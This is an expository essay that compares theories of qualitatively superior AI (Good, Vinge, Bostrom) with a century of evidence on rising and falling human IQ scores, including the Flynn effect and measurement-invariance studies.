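# Whether AI intelligence can grow in kind, compared with the record of human cognitive change

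## The claim and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field of thought. The idea dates from the 1960s, and most writing on it now concerns artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work people do with their minds. Writers disagree about when such a system might exist, how it would behave, and what "more intelligent" would mean for it. The system might think as people do, only faster and with more facts, or its intelligence might differ from human intelligence in kind, roughly as a person's differs from a dog's.

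The case for a difference in kind rests largely on a contrast between two rates of change. Evolution shapes the human brain over thousands of generations, so a person born today has nearly the same brain as a person born five hundred years ago. Engineers can change an AI system's size, internal layout and method of learning, and the leading developers release new systems every few months. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) argued that better architectures and learning algorithms, which he called the "qualitative" advantages of machines, may matter even more than speed and memory, though they are harder to predict. He added that each copy of a machine mind could start life with everything its predecessors had learned, which no human child can do. The strongest form of the claim is that engineers can rebuild AI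 at will while the human brain stays nearly fixed, so AI should overtake human intelligence and could become more than a faster version of it.

### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought someone would probably build one within the twentieth century, which did not happen. He came closer on how it would be built, since he expected "vast artificial neural circuitry" and today's leading systems are artificial neural networks.

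Good's definition concerns results, so a machine might satisfy it through speed alone. But he did not think calculating speed was all that mattered. In a remark reprinted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he said that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and people had the advantage in imagination. A new kind of mind enters his argument only with the later machines that other machines would design, and he declined to guess what principles those would use.

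In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence, which Good had not done. "Weak superhumanity" is human thinking made faster. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given years of their own time, the prisoners would surely find a way out. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, and he admitted that it was hard to say what it would be like. As an analogy, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. The analogy makes it plausible that speed cannot close every gap between minds, but it leaves open whether there is a similar gap above people.

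Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, turned Vinge's two forms into three. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on problems its members can split up and work on in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, even if it is no better than people at ordinary ones. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the book for an online reading group, Bostrom held that the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at, but have the same "indirect reach", since any of them could eventually produce the others.

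Whether a group counts as a collective superintelligence depends on the period it is compared with. Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's online encyclopedia, define it as a system that vastly outstrips "any current cognitive system", so present-day humanity cannot qualify. But Bostrom suggested that growth in population and organization since the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, had made humanity superintelligent by the standard of that time. If so, people have already undergone one of his three changes without much change in their brains.

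The claim about kind rests on the quality form, which has the weakest definition of the three. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, describe a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", which is circular. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* made the same complaint about the book's phrase "vastly qualitatively smarter", and would have preferred the ability to solve problems of vastly higher complexity. Another participant thought the category was a grab-bag for improvements that nobody measures in a simple way. Bostrom illustrated the idea with the gap between other animals and people, and with people who lack one specific ability, such as those with congenital amusia, who cannot recognize or hum simple tunes but otherwise function normally. These examples convey what he had in mind, but a reader cannot use them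 to decide a new case.

Speed and quality are also hard to separate. Suppose a programmer replaces a search method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log n. For a million items, the count falls from a trillion steps to about twenty million. The new method is only faster, but someone using it to search through possible designs will find good ones that the old method would never have reached in time, and the result looks like better thinking. A participant in the same discussion proposed telling the two apart by watching how a system improves. Steady gains in speed shorten every task steadily, while better methods can abruptly cut the time for certain tasks.

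### Measuring people and machines

A firmer definition needs some vocabulary, most of it from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities.

An intelligence test usually combines several shorter tests, such as word meanings, mental arithmetic and puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. The number of right answers means little by itself, so the test's publisher first gives the test to a large sample of people of each age. The publisher then works out two figures for each age group: the average score, or mean, and the standard deviation, which expresses how widely scores spread around the mean. To get the standard deviation, one takes each person's distance from the mean, squares it, averages the squares and takes the square root. An IQ is a person's position on this scale, with the mean set at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points:

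IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − mean) ÷ standard deviation

If the mean on a test is 40 right answers and the standard deviation is 8, a person with 52 right answers is one and a half standard deviations above the mean and has an IQ of 122.5. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in fifty scores above 130. An IQ shows where a person stands among contemporaries, not how much intelligence they have, so a person with an IQ of 140 does not have twice the intelligence of a person with 70. Average IQ cannot rise on an up-to-date test because publishers reset the mean to 100 with each new sample. To see change between generations, researchers have to score both generations against the same norms.

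People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations between every pair of tests the positive manifold. The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that best accounts for those correlations. A common way to estimate something like g is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation among test-takers as possible. If that sum captures most of the variation, one number describes the test-takers fairly well. The brain need not contain one thing corresponding to that number, since many overlapping abilities could produce the same pattern. The general factor also describes only differences within a group. If everyone gained ten points on every test, the correlations would stay the same, and an analyst who looked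 only at them would miss the gain.

Psychologists also distinguish fluid from crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence is reasoning on unfamiliar problems, such as the shape puzzles. Crystallized intelligence is the use of acquired knowledge, as in a vocabulary test. The two correlate, but fluid performance tends to decline from early adulthood, while vocabulary holds up or grows into late middle age.

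The AI systems at issue are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, which its developers first train to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, often by rewarding correct answers. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Unlike an IQ, it has a ceiling and can rise for every model at once. It also depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers chose, so a rise from 50 to 60 percent need not represent the same progress as a rise from 80 to 90.

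### Three senses of a change of kind

With this vocabulary, "qualitative change" can mean three definite things, and a mind could undergo one of them without the others.

One kind of change is a change of structure, in which abilities come to relate to one another differently, so that scores from before and after no longer measure the same thing. For example, a young child works out 7 + 8 by counting, so a timed sheet of sums mainly measures how fast and accurately the child counts. A few years later the same child remembers the answers and scores higher, but the sheet now mainly measures memory.

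David Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for this sort of change in language models. He treated each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as one test in a battery, using data on 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. All 28 pairwise correlations among 8 of the benchmarks were positive, so the models, too, showed a positive manifold. On a core battery of 5 benchmarks and 19 models, the share of variance explained by the first principal component fell from 90 percent to 77 percent by 2024. The makeup of the general factor shifted at the same time, as models began to use outside tools for some of their reasoning. Krakauer takes this as evidence that specialization is developing beneath the general factor. He calls the results preliminary, and 19 models is a small sample for estimating correlations, but researchers could use the method to detect a change of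 structure in a machine.

Sudden appearance means that an ability absent in smaller or earlier systems is present in larger or later ones, with no gradual build-up. The linguist Noam Chomsky has proposed that the core of human grammar arose from one small genetic change, which would make language a human example, though many other researchers think it evolved gradually. A much-discussed machine example is arithmetic in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020. The largest version got most three-digit additions right, while smaller versions with the same basic design got few or none. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps occur in the models' abilities or result from the way those abilities are scored.

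The most demanding sense is wider reach, where one mind can solve problems that another could not solve with any amount of time and notes. The standard illustration is Vinge's dog, which could never solve some problems that people can. Some differences in reach between machines can be proved. A neural network with two layers of adjustable connections can learn to detect whether exactly one of two switches is on, which a network with a single layer cannot learn however long its designers train it.

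The words "and notes" matter because people can use notes, whereas the dog and the single-layer network cannot. A person with amusia could write down the pitches from an electronic tuner and compare them with a printed score to identify a tune without ever hearing it as one. By this standard, amusia, one of Bostrom's own examples, removes a skill but does not reduce reach. The standard also makes it hard to show that a machine has wider reach than people, because a person can in principle carry out any computation by hand, as Bostrom conceded in a note to his book.

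### Four things called intelligence

A claim that intelligence has grown, in people or machines, may refer to any of four things. Latent ability is what psychologists infer from a pattern of test scores because they cannot observe it directly. A test score is the observed result. An acquired skill is competence at a particular activity, which may or may not carry over to others. Power over the environment is what a person, group or machine can bring about in the world.

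If a woman practices pattern puzzles for a month before an intelligence test, her score rises and she gains a skill, but her ability to reason about anything else may not change. If her employer then puts fifty people under her, her power grows while her score, skill and reasoning ability stay the same. These four things can also change separately in machines. Engineers can raise a model's benchmark score without altering the model by improving the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test.

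Arguments about superintelligence often switch between these meanings. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces three conceptions of intelligence through Bostrom's book: the ability to do most human mental tasks, a quantity along a single dimension, and skill at prediction and planning. According to the essay, the argument for an intelligence explosion needs the first conception at one step and the second at the next. A machine better than people at every mental task would be better at designing AI, but exponential growth in "intelligence" presupposes a single quantity, and a bundle of separate skills might need separate work on each. A commenter replied that a machine could improve on several variables at once, and that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all reasoning ability. The first half of that reply is mathematically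 sound, since several linked quantities can grow exponentially together. Whether an AI system's skills are linked in that way is an empirical question. A general factor in test scores does not settle it, because skills whose scores correlate across models need not improve one another.

A blog post, *machine learning futures 6* (2016), raises a related difficulty with the idea of machines surpassing people in every respect. Unlike people, computers can communicate their results about as fast as they compute them. If human emotional intelligence grew out of people's limited ability to communicate, a machine without that limit might never reproduce it, and so might never surpass people in every respect. This is conjecture, but it fits with the possibility that a machine could differ from people in kind without surpassing them in everything.

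Power is the easiest of the four to mistake for intelligence. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* page, which introduces Bostrom's book, says that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas, and attributes this to our "cleverer brains". Clever brains were presumably necessary, but human power has also multiplied many times during periods when the brain hardly changed.

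The claim about humans therefore needs as much testing as the claim about machines. Bostrom denied that human brain power is a fixed constant, and listed education, infant nutrition, reduced pollution and aids as simple as a notepad among the things that can raise it. Average performance on intelligence tests rose by almost two standard deviations in about a century, far too fast for genetic evolution to be the main cause. Scores can thus change a lot while the brain stays nearly the same, so the premise of "modest human change" may be true of latent ability but false of skill, or false of both.

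## A century of intelligence test scores

Psychologists call the rise in average test scores the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist at the University of Otago in New Zealand who documented it in the 1980s. Other researchers had noticed rising scores decades earlier, but Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, report that most of them attributed the gains to statistical artifacts or sampling error. Their suspicion was reasonable, because both usual ways of measuring the effect can give misleading results.

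### Two ways to compare generations

In one design, the same people take an old and a new version of a test. Suppose a group averages 100 on a version with norms from 2020 and 106 on a version with norms from 2000. A group that is average for 2020 would then have been six points above average in 2000, so the public must have improved by six points in twenty years, or three points per decade.

This design has three weak points. People do better on the second test they take because of practice, so careful researchers give half the group the old version first and half the new one. Publishers also change the questions and instructions when they revise a test. *Digging In* (Trudel, Winter and Kaufman, 2025) cites revisions that added teaching items to one part of a children's test and asked for a second reason in another, which makes it hard to tell whether scores changed because people performed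 better or because the task was different. The two norm samples may also include different kinds of people. The third edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), one of the most widely used tests, had stricter rules than earlier editions for excluding people from its sample. *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) reports one analyst's conclusion that this probably inflated the sample's scores, which would make the rise since the previous edition look larger than it was.

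In the other design, successive cohorts take the same test. Armies with compulsory service have produced the best data, since they test most young men of each birth year at about the same age. As the culture changes, words in a vocabulary test drop out of use, and people who carry calculators get less practice at mental arithmetic. The mix of people taking the test can change too. Average scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, fell while IQ scores rose, and Pietschnig and Voracek think this was probably because a wider range of students had begun to take the SAT.

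Test-taking habits affect both designs. Imagine a 60-question test with five options per question, a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 8. Someone who knows 40 answers and leaves the rest blank scores 40. Guessing at the other 20 would raise that person's expected score to 44, a gain of 7.5 IQ points. Pietschnig and Voracek cite direct evidence that more guessing contributed to the gains. They doubt that it was the main cause, partly because scores were already rising before multiple-choice group tests became common.

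### The size and course of the rise

Pietschnig and Voracek pooled 219 studies containing 271 separate samples, with almost four million people from 31 countries. The earliest comparison came from a revision of the Stanford-Binet test and covered 1909 to 1932, and the latest data were from 2013. They sorted the results by type of test. Fluid scores rose by 0.41 IQ points a year, spatial scores (from tasks such as mentally rotating a cube) by 0.30, and crystallized scores by 0.21. Full-scale IQ, which averages several kinds of subtest, rose by 0.28 points a year. Over the whole period that comes to

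0.28 points × 104 years ≈ 29 points

or just under two standard deviations. About nine in ten of the full-scale comparisons showed a gain, so the average does not depend on a few unusual countries.

The rise was uneven. Pietschnig and Voracek used a method that fits a chain of straight lines to the data and finds the years in which the slope changes. For full-scale IQ it gave these rates:

| Period | Gain in IQ points per decade |
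|---|---|
| Early 20th century | 0.8 |
| 1920s to 1935 | 7.2 |
| 1935 to 1947 | 2.1 |
| 1947 to 1976 | 3.0 |
| 1976 to 2013 | 2.3 |

The dip around the Second World War is consistent with hunger and stress in the countries worst affected, though Pietschnig and Voracek did not test that explanation. The curve also averages whatever data exist for each year, so some of its bends may reflect which countries supplied results. The slowdown in recent decades is better supported, because it appeared in every type of test and on separate continents. After 1987, crystallized scores rose only 0.04 points a year, while fluid scores rose at about half their long-run rate.

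In 2014, Trahan and colleagues reached a similar overall figure from a narrower body of evidence, test manuals and studies with British and American norms collected between 1951 and 2010. According to Dworak and colleagues, Trahan's group found a gain of 2.31 points per decade, or 2.93 after excluding older data. Trahan's group relied on people who had taken two tests, whereas Pietschnig and Voracek also included many studies of successive cohorts, so a bias peculiar to one design is unlikely to account for the whole effect.

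Rates of gain differ widely between places. In rural Kenya, children's scores rose by about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998, roughly six times the global rate. King's College London's *Intelligence test meta-analysis supports Flynn effect* reports that scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of pattern puzzles, rose faster in low-income countries, based on results published from 1950 to 2014. In German-speaking countries, crystallized scores rose about as fast as fluid scores did in English-speaking ones. A single worldwide rate is therefore useful for describing the overall size of the effect but not for estimating the gain in any one country.

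### Slowdown and reversal

In several countries, scores have stopped rising or begun to fall. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries and a broader synthesis that found them in thirteen countries on four continents. Most of the declines are small compared with the earlier gains. Dworak and colleagues list falls of 2.0 points in Finland (1997–2009) and 3.8 points in France (1999–2009).

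Norway has the most informative data. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), the Oslo economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg used military test scores for men born from 1962 to 1991. Average scores rose for men born up to 1975 and fell for those born later. One proposed explanation was that less able parents had more children than others, which would lower the average over time through genetic inheritance. Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested this by comparing brothers. Brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, so a change in which couples have children would not make younger brothers score below older ones. The economists found both the rise and the fall among brothers, which means that the cause was environmental.

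In Marginal Revolution's *Is the reversal of the Flynn Effect environmental?* (2018), a commentator interpreted the result as showing, in part, that later-born brothers score lower. Birth order might contribute to the fall, but a constant disadvantage for younger brothers cannot produce a rise in one period and a fall in the next. The genetic explanation also conflicts with the data on family size, at least in Norway. Bratsberg and Rogeberg reported in a later summary, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), that men with higher scores had more children than men with lower scores. They did not identify which part of the environment had changed.

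Some of the Norwegian decline may come from the test itself. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (2026), a review of research on conscripts, describes a sharp drop in arithmetic and vocabulary scores starting in the mid-1990s, when men born around 1975 reached testing age. One group of researchers attributed the drop to people relying on digital tools for calculation and to outdated words in the vocabulary test. The review also cites a recent study of the Norwegian Armed Forces that traced the changes over time mainly to shifts in how the test works and to growing specialization in particular skills. The comparison of brothers cannot rule this out, because a younger brother faces the same aging vocabulary list as everyone else his age.

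Dworak and colleagues analyzed answers from 394,378 adults in the United States who took a free online test between 2006 and 2018. Overall scores fell, as did scores on pattern puzzles and on letter and number series, whether the researchers grouped people by age, education or gender. They counted only changes of at least 0.02 standard deviations (0.3 IQ points) a year, so the declines that qualified were about as fast as the earlier rise. Verbal reasoning scores also fell, but too slowly to qualify, and scores on three-dimensional rotation rose. The participants chose to visit the website, and they were different people each year. If the site came to attract more casual visitors, scores would fall without any change in the population, and grouping people by age and education would not correct for this. But a general loss of effort would not easily explain the rise in rotation scores.

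The latest revision of the WAIS gives a smaller but better controlled comparison. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) compares the scores of 186 people aged 16 to 90 who took both the fourth edition, normed in 2007 and 2008, and the fifth, normed in 2023. Half took the fourth edition first. The results implied a gain of 1.2 points per decade, compared with 2.6 to 2.8 in the comparable study of the previous revision. A second group of 98 sixteen-year-olds, who took a children's test and the new adult one, gave the same estimate.

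Winter and colleagues list the small sample as a limitation, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. The two scores correlated at 0.92. If both have a standard deviation of 15, the gap between one person's two scores has a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the average gap across 186 people has a standard error of about 0.4. Over the fifteen and a half years, a rise of three points per decade would have produced an average gap of about 4.6 points, compared with about 1.9 at the observed rate. Changes to the test and the COVID-19 pandemic, which came between the two sets of norms, are larger sources of uncertainty.

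The difference can affect whether a defendant can be executed. In 2002 the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability, a diagnosis that usually requires an IQ of around 70 or below. Under professional guidelines, examiners should subtract 0.3 points for every year since the publisher collected a test's norms. A defendant who scored 74 on the fourth edition in 2023 would have a corrected IQ of about 69 under that rule, and about 72 at the newer rate.

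Different abilities are also moving in different directions. Among the sixteen-year-olds, Trudel and colleagues found gains of 3.0 points in fluid reasoning and 2.1 in processing speed, but losses of 1.2 in verbal comprehension and 1.8 in working memory. Changes vary with age and ability level too. Platt and colleagues, in *The Flynn effect for fluid IQ may not generalize to all ages* (2019), scored 10,073 American adolescents on one set of puzzles against norms from 1989 and from 2003. The overall average hardly changed between those dates, but scores rose by 2.3 points among thirteen-year-olds and fell by 1.6 among eighteen-year-olds. They rose by 3.5 points among those with IQs of 130 or more and fell by 4.9 among those with IQs of 70 or less.

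A 2025 study of Austrian Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers, *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, reported gains on all twelve subtests from 1992 to 2007. Only three subtests had data up to 2016, and scores on one, verbal analogies, fell by 0.3 points a year. The study covered about two hundred people in selected occupations, so it adds little to the evidence on national trends. Its fastest gain, 2.37 points a year in verbal arithmetic, would amount to 35 points in fifteen years, and a gain that large is more likely to reflect who applied and how they prepared than a change in ability.

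The American studies also have conflicting results on matrix puzzles. Scores on these fell in the online sample, while fluid reasoning scores rose among the sixteen-year-olds. The safest reading is that the broad rise in scores has slowed in rich countries and reversed in some.

### Flynn's paradox

If scores rose by about 29 points in a century, the average person at its start would have an IQ of about 71 by the norms at its end. *Solving the IQ Puzzle* (Flynn, 2007) gives a range of 50 to 70 for Americans of 1900. The figure of 70 corresponds to a gain of about three points per decade, and 50 to the five points per decade that Flynn estimated for Raven's matrices. If the average were 70, half the population would fall below the usual threshold for intellectual disability. The implied average is almost as low for years with good test data. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, quoted in Wikipedia's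 *Flynn effect*, calculated that Americans tested in 1932 would average 80 by later norms, with nearly a quarter of them in the range then labeled "deficient".

This is not credible as a description of competence. The adults of 1900 ran farms, railways and courts, and most of them managed their own affairs without help, which people with a serious intellectual disability usually cannot do. Flynn supported this with the Vineland scale, which measures how well people cope with daily life. Children tested in the 2000s did no better on communication and social skills than children tested in 1984, although IQ scores had risen in between. They did worse on daily living skills, partly because the scale still included hemming clothes. The comparison covers only two decades, so it cannot show how people coped in 1900, but it shows that IQ scores can rise without any gain in everyday competence.

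Flynn's solution was that people in 1900 were no less intelligent but used their minds on different things. A child in 1900, asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a modern child says that both are mammals. The Similarities subtest of the Wechsler test for children gives full marks for the second answer and none for the first. American children gained 24 points on Similarities in 55 years, but only about three points each on vocabulary, arithmetic and general information.

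Because gains differ so much between subtests, the projected average IQ for 1900 depends on which subtest is used. Projecting back from 2007 gives an average of about 53 at the Similarities rate and about 94 at the vocabulary rate. An IQ of 70 for the people of 1900 is therefore an average of very different results, and does not mean they were weak at everything. Whether any part of the rise was a gain in g is a separate question.

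Adults of different generations may differ more in conversation than Flynn first thought. In 2007 he wrote that a high school graduate and his grandfather could discuss a novel as equals because vocabulary had hardly changed, but he was relying on children's scores. In a later interview, Smithsonian magazine's *Are You Smarter Than Your Grandfather?*, he reported that adult vocabulary had risen by 17.4 points between 1953 and 2006, compared with 4 points for schoolchildren, and he linked the difference partly to the growth of higher education. He still declined to call the later generation smarter, preferring "modern".

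Identical twins who grow up apart have much more similar IQs than two random people, which seems to leave little room for the environment, yet the gains between generations require a powerful environmental effect. Flynn and the economist William Dickens proposed that small genetic advantages attract better environments. A boy who is slightly taller and quicker than average plays more basketball, makes the school team and gets professional coaching, and his twin in another city does the same. Researchers comparing the twins would attribute their similar skill to genes, even though practice and coaching produced much of it. If the whole society then takes up basketball, everyone practices more and the average skill rises, although no one's genes have changed. Pietschnig and Voracek found no direct evidence for such social multipliers as of 2015. The argument still shows that a trait can be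 highly heritable within a generation and change a great deal between generations.

### Before 1909

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first widely used intelligence test in France in 1905, so no comparable scores exist for earlier centuries. Researchers can reach back a little further by sorting people by birth year. For example, they can compare a sixty-year-old who took a test in 1940, and so was born in 1880, with a sixty-year-old who took the same test in 1990. But people who live to sixty and agree to take a test are not a random sample of those born in their year.

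Projecting a rise of 0.28 points a year backward gives absurd average IQs of about 40 in 1800 and about 12 in 1700. So either the rise began fairly recently, or IQ points lose their meaning across such large gaps. The low rate that Pietschnig and Voracek found for the early twentieth century fits a recent start, but it is based on limited evidence. There are no direct measurements of human intelligence for most of the "recent centuries" in which it supposedly changed little.

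Some researchers have used reaction times as a substitute for intelligence tests. In the 1880s the English scientist Francis Galton timed how quickly thousands of visitors to his London laboratory responded to a signal. They averaged a little under 190 milliseconds, while many modern studies report around 250. People who react faster tend to score somewhat higher on intelligence tests, so the psychologist Michael Woodley and colleagues argued in 2013 that general intelligence had fallen by roughly 14 IQ points since Victorian times. Pietschnig and Voracek mention later work by Woodley's group that attributed slower reactions to higher birth rates among less able people.

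Critics dispute both the measurements and the inference. Galton used a mechanical device, whereas many modern studies use computers, whose screens and keyboards can add tens of milliseconds to each response, a large part of the gap of about 60 milliseconds. Galton's visitors also chose to be measured, and many paid a fee, while modern samples are drawn from other groups. Even if reactions did slow down, the conversion to IQ points is doubtful. The correlation between simple reaction time and IQ is modest and describes people living at the same time, so average reaction time could have changed because of something that doesn't affect reasoning.

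## Whether people became more able or only scored higher

Test scores can rise, just as reactions can slow, without any change in how well people reason. A later generation might score higher because its members reason better, or because they have seen more puzzles like those on the test. Psychologists try to separate these explanations with the factor model, which predicts what pattern the gains should follow if only ability rose.

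### What a rise in ability predicts

The model gives the score that a person of a certain latent ability should get on a particular test:

expected score = intercept + loading × latent ability

Latent ability is measured here in standard deviations from the earlier generation's average. The intercept is the expected score of someone at that average. The loading is how many standard deviations the expected score rises for each standard deviation of ability. Actual scores differ from expected scores because of luck and because each test also requires skills specific to it.

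Researchers estimate loadings from the correlations between tests. If two tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 on g and share nothing else, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Eleven tests yield 55 correlations, more than enough to estimate the eleven loadings.

Now suppose that average ability rises between two generations while intercepts and loadings stay the same. The earlier generation's average latent ability is zero by definition, so its average score on each test equals the intercept. The later generation's average score is the intercept plus the loading times the rise in ability. Subtracting one from the other gives

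gain in score = loading × rise in ability

The gains must therefore be proportional to the loadings. If ability rises by 0.5 standard deviations, a test with a loading of 0.8 should show a gain of 0.40 and a test with a loading of 0.4 a gain of 0.20. Suppose researchers instead observe gains of 0.10 and 0.60:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gain predicted from a rise of 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
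| Observed gain | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Rise in ability implied by the observed gain | 0.125 | 1.5 |

Ability cannot have risen by both 0.125 and 1.5 standard deviations. If the loadings have stayed the same, at least one test's intercept must have changed, so people of equal ability from different generations have different expected scores on that test. Under measurement invariance, their expected scores would be the same.

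A failure of invariance does not show how much ability rose. The observed gains in the table are consistent with a rise in ability of 0.5, if the intercept of test A fell by 0.30 and that of test B rose by 0.40. They are equally consistent with no rise in ability, if the intercepts rose by 0.10 and 0.60. To choose between these accounts, a researcher has to assume that the intercepts of certain tests did not change and use those tests as the reference for measuring the change in ability. Much of the disagreement about the Flynn effect arises because evidence that something besides ability changed does not establish that ability stayed the same.

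The usual check for invariance is a multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, which fits the model to both generations at once. The analyst first requires only that the same tests depend on the same factors in each generation, then adds equal loadings, intercepts and residual variances in turn. If the model fits much worse after one of these steps, invariance fails at that step. Lubke (2003) argued that researchers can use such models to examine together what explains differences within a group, what explains differences between groups, and whether the test measures the same factors in each group. The distinction between the first two questions matters for the Flynn effect because differences between classmates need not have the same causes as differences between generations.

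The check cannot distinguish a rise in ability from another influence that raises each test's score in proportion to that test's loading. If a whole generation became more willing to guess, and this helped most on the tests with the highest loadings, the higher scores would appear in the model as a rise in ability.

### Invariance and g loadings

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied this check to five data sets. Three were Dutch: adult Wechsler scores from 1967 to 1999, aptitude test scores from 1984 to 1995, and scores on a children's intelligence test from 1982 to 1993. The other two were from earlier studies in Estonia and Denmark. They concluded that invariance between generations was "untenable". They found uniform bias, meaning that one generation had the same advantage at every level of ability, which is what a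 shifted intercept produces. But they found it in only some subtests, so the result does not show that the whole rise in scores is an artifact.

The same question arises for the Wechsler tests, which supply much of the evidence on the Flynn effect. Beaujean (2014) pointed out that the properties of test questions and scores can change over time even if ability does not. Beaujean argued that a difference between average scores is only preliminary evidence about the size and nature of the effect unless researchers examine the tests themselves.

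Gains can also vary from question to question, even within a test with only one type of puzzle. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* compared how two groups of the same age, but from different generations, performed on series-completion problems. Its results suggest that researchers can predict which questions will show the largest gains by analyzing the reasoning involved.

Such shifts can also produce a false decline, and probably did in France, where IQ scores fell by 3.8 points between 1999 and 2009. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later analysis of the French data found that some questions had worked differently for the two groups, and found no evidence of a real fall.

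An older and simpler approach, the method of correlated vectors, correlates the subtests' g loadings with their score gains. A positive correlation means that subtests with higher loadings tended to gain more. Armstrong and Woodley (2013) cited results from this method as one of two lines of evidence that the Flynn effect "is not occurring on g". They contrasted the effect with influences that are at least partly biological, such as inbreeding, which generally have larger effects on subtests with higher loadings. Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier pooled studies of gains and loadings in 2013 and found a negative relation overall. Other studies, including one by Roberto Colom and colleagues in 2001, found a positive relation.

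Armstrong and Woodley drew a stronger conclusion than the method can support. Suppose three tests have g loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and g rises by 0.3 standard deviations. The rise adds 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12 to the scores. If practice then adds nothing on the first test, 0.2 on the second and 0.4 on the third, the total gains are 0.24, 0.38 and 0.52. These gains correlate with the loadings at −1, even though g rose. A negative correlation, like a failure of invariance, shows only that something besides g changed.

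### The Louisville children

Most studies of this question have compared either successive generations or successive versions of a test, and most have tested each person only once. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) avoids both limits by using data from the Louisville Twin Study, whose staff tested children in and around Louisville, Kentucky, from 1957 to 1999. The data cover 1,187 children and 3,844 test sessions at ages 7, 8, 9, 12 and 15, and 87 percent of the children took a test at two or more ages. The publisher revised the children's Wechsler test twice in that period, so the staff used three versions.

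This let Giangrande and colleagues apply both of the usual designs to one group of children. They estimated a cohort effect and a test-version effect. The cohort effect is the advantage of later-born children over earlier-born children who took the same version of the test at the same age. The test-version effect is the drop in scores when a newer version replaced an older one.

Both effects appeared. Full-scale IQ rose by 3.05 points for each decade of later birth, verbal IQ by 3.12 and performance IQ by 2.93. Performance IQ comes from tasks such as copying a pattern with blocks and roughly measures fluid intelligence. The researchers also estimated g as a single factor behind eleven subtests and found a gain of 3.10 points per decade. The two revisions of the test together lowered the estimate of g by an average of 10.84 points. The three versions came out in 1949, 1974 and 1991, so that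 is about 2.6 points per decade, reasonably close to the 3.10-point gain by birth year.

To find out whether the gains followed the loadings, Giangrande and colleagues added two terms to the factor model:

subtest score = intercept + loading × g + effect of birth date + effect of test version

In this equation, a rise in g already raises every subtest in proportion to its loading. The added terms pick up whatever is left over, and they should be zero if g accounts for the whole gain. The researchers fitted the model eleven times, adding the terms to a different subtest each time. At least one of them differed significantly from zero in eight of the eleven subtests. Birth date had a significant effect of its own on six, after a correction for the number of comparisons:

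| Subtest | Gain beyond what g predicts (IQ points per decade) |
|---|---|
| Coding (matching symbols to digits against the clock) | +3.25 |
| Picture Arrangement (putting pictures in story order) | +3.20 |
| Picture Completion (finding the missing part) | +1.15 |
| Similarities | −1.10 |
| Information | −1.90 |
| Vocabulary | −3.25 |

Scores on the three performance subtests rose more than expected from the gain in g, and scores on the three verbal subtests rose less. Giangrande and colleagues describe these deviations as small to moderate, but the largest, for Coding and Vocabulary, are as big as the estimated gain in g itself. The g loadings of those two subtests are therefore a poor guide to how much their scores changed.

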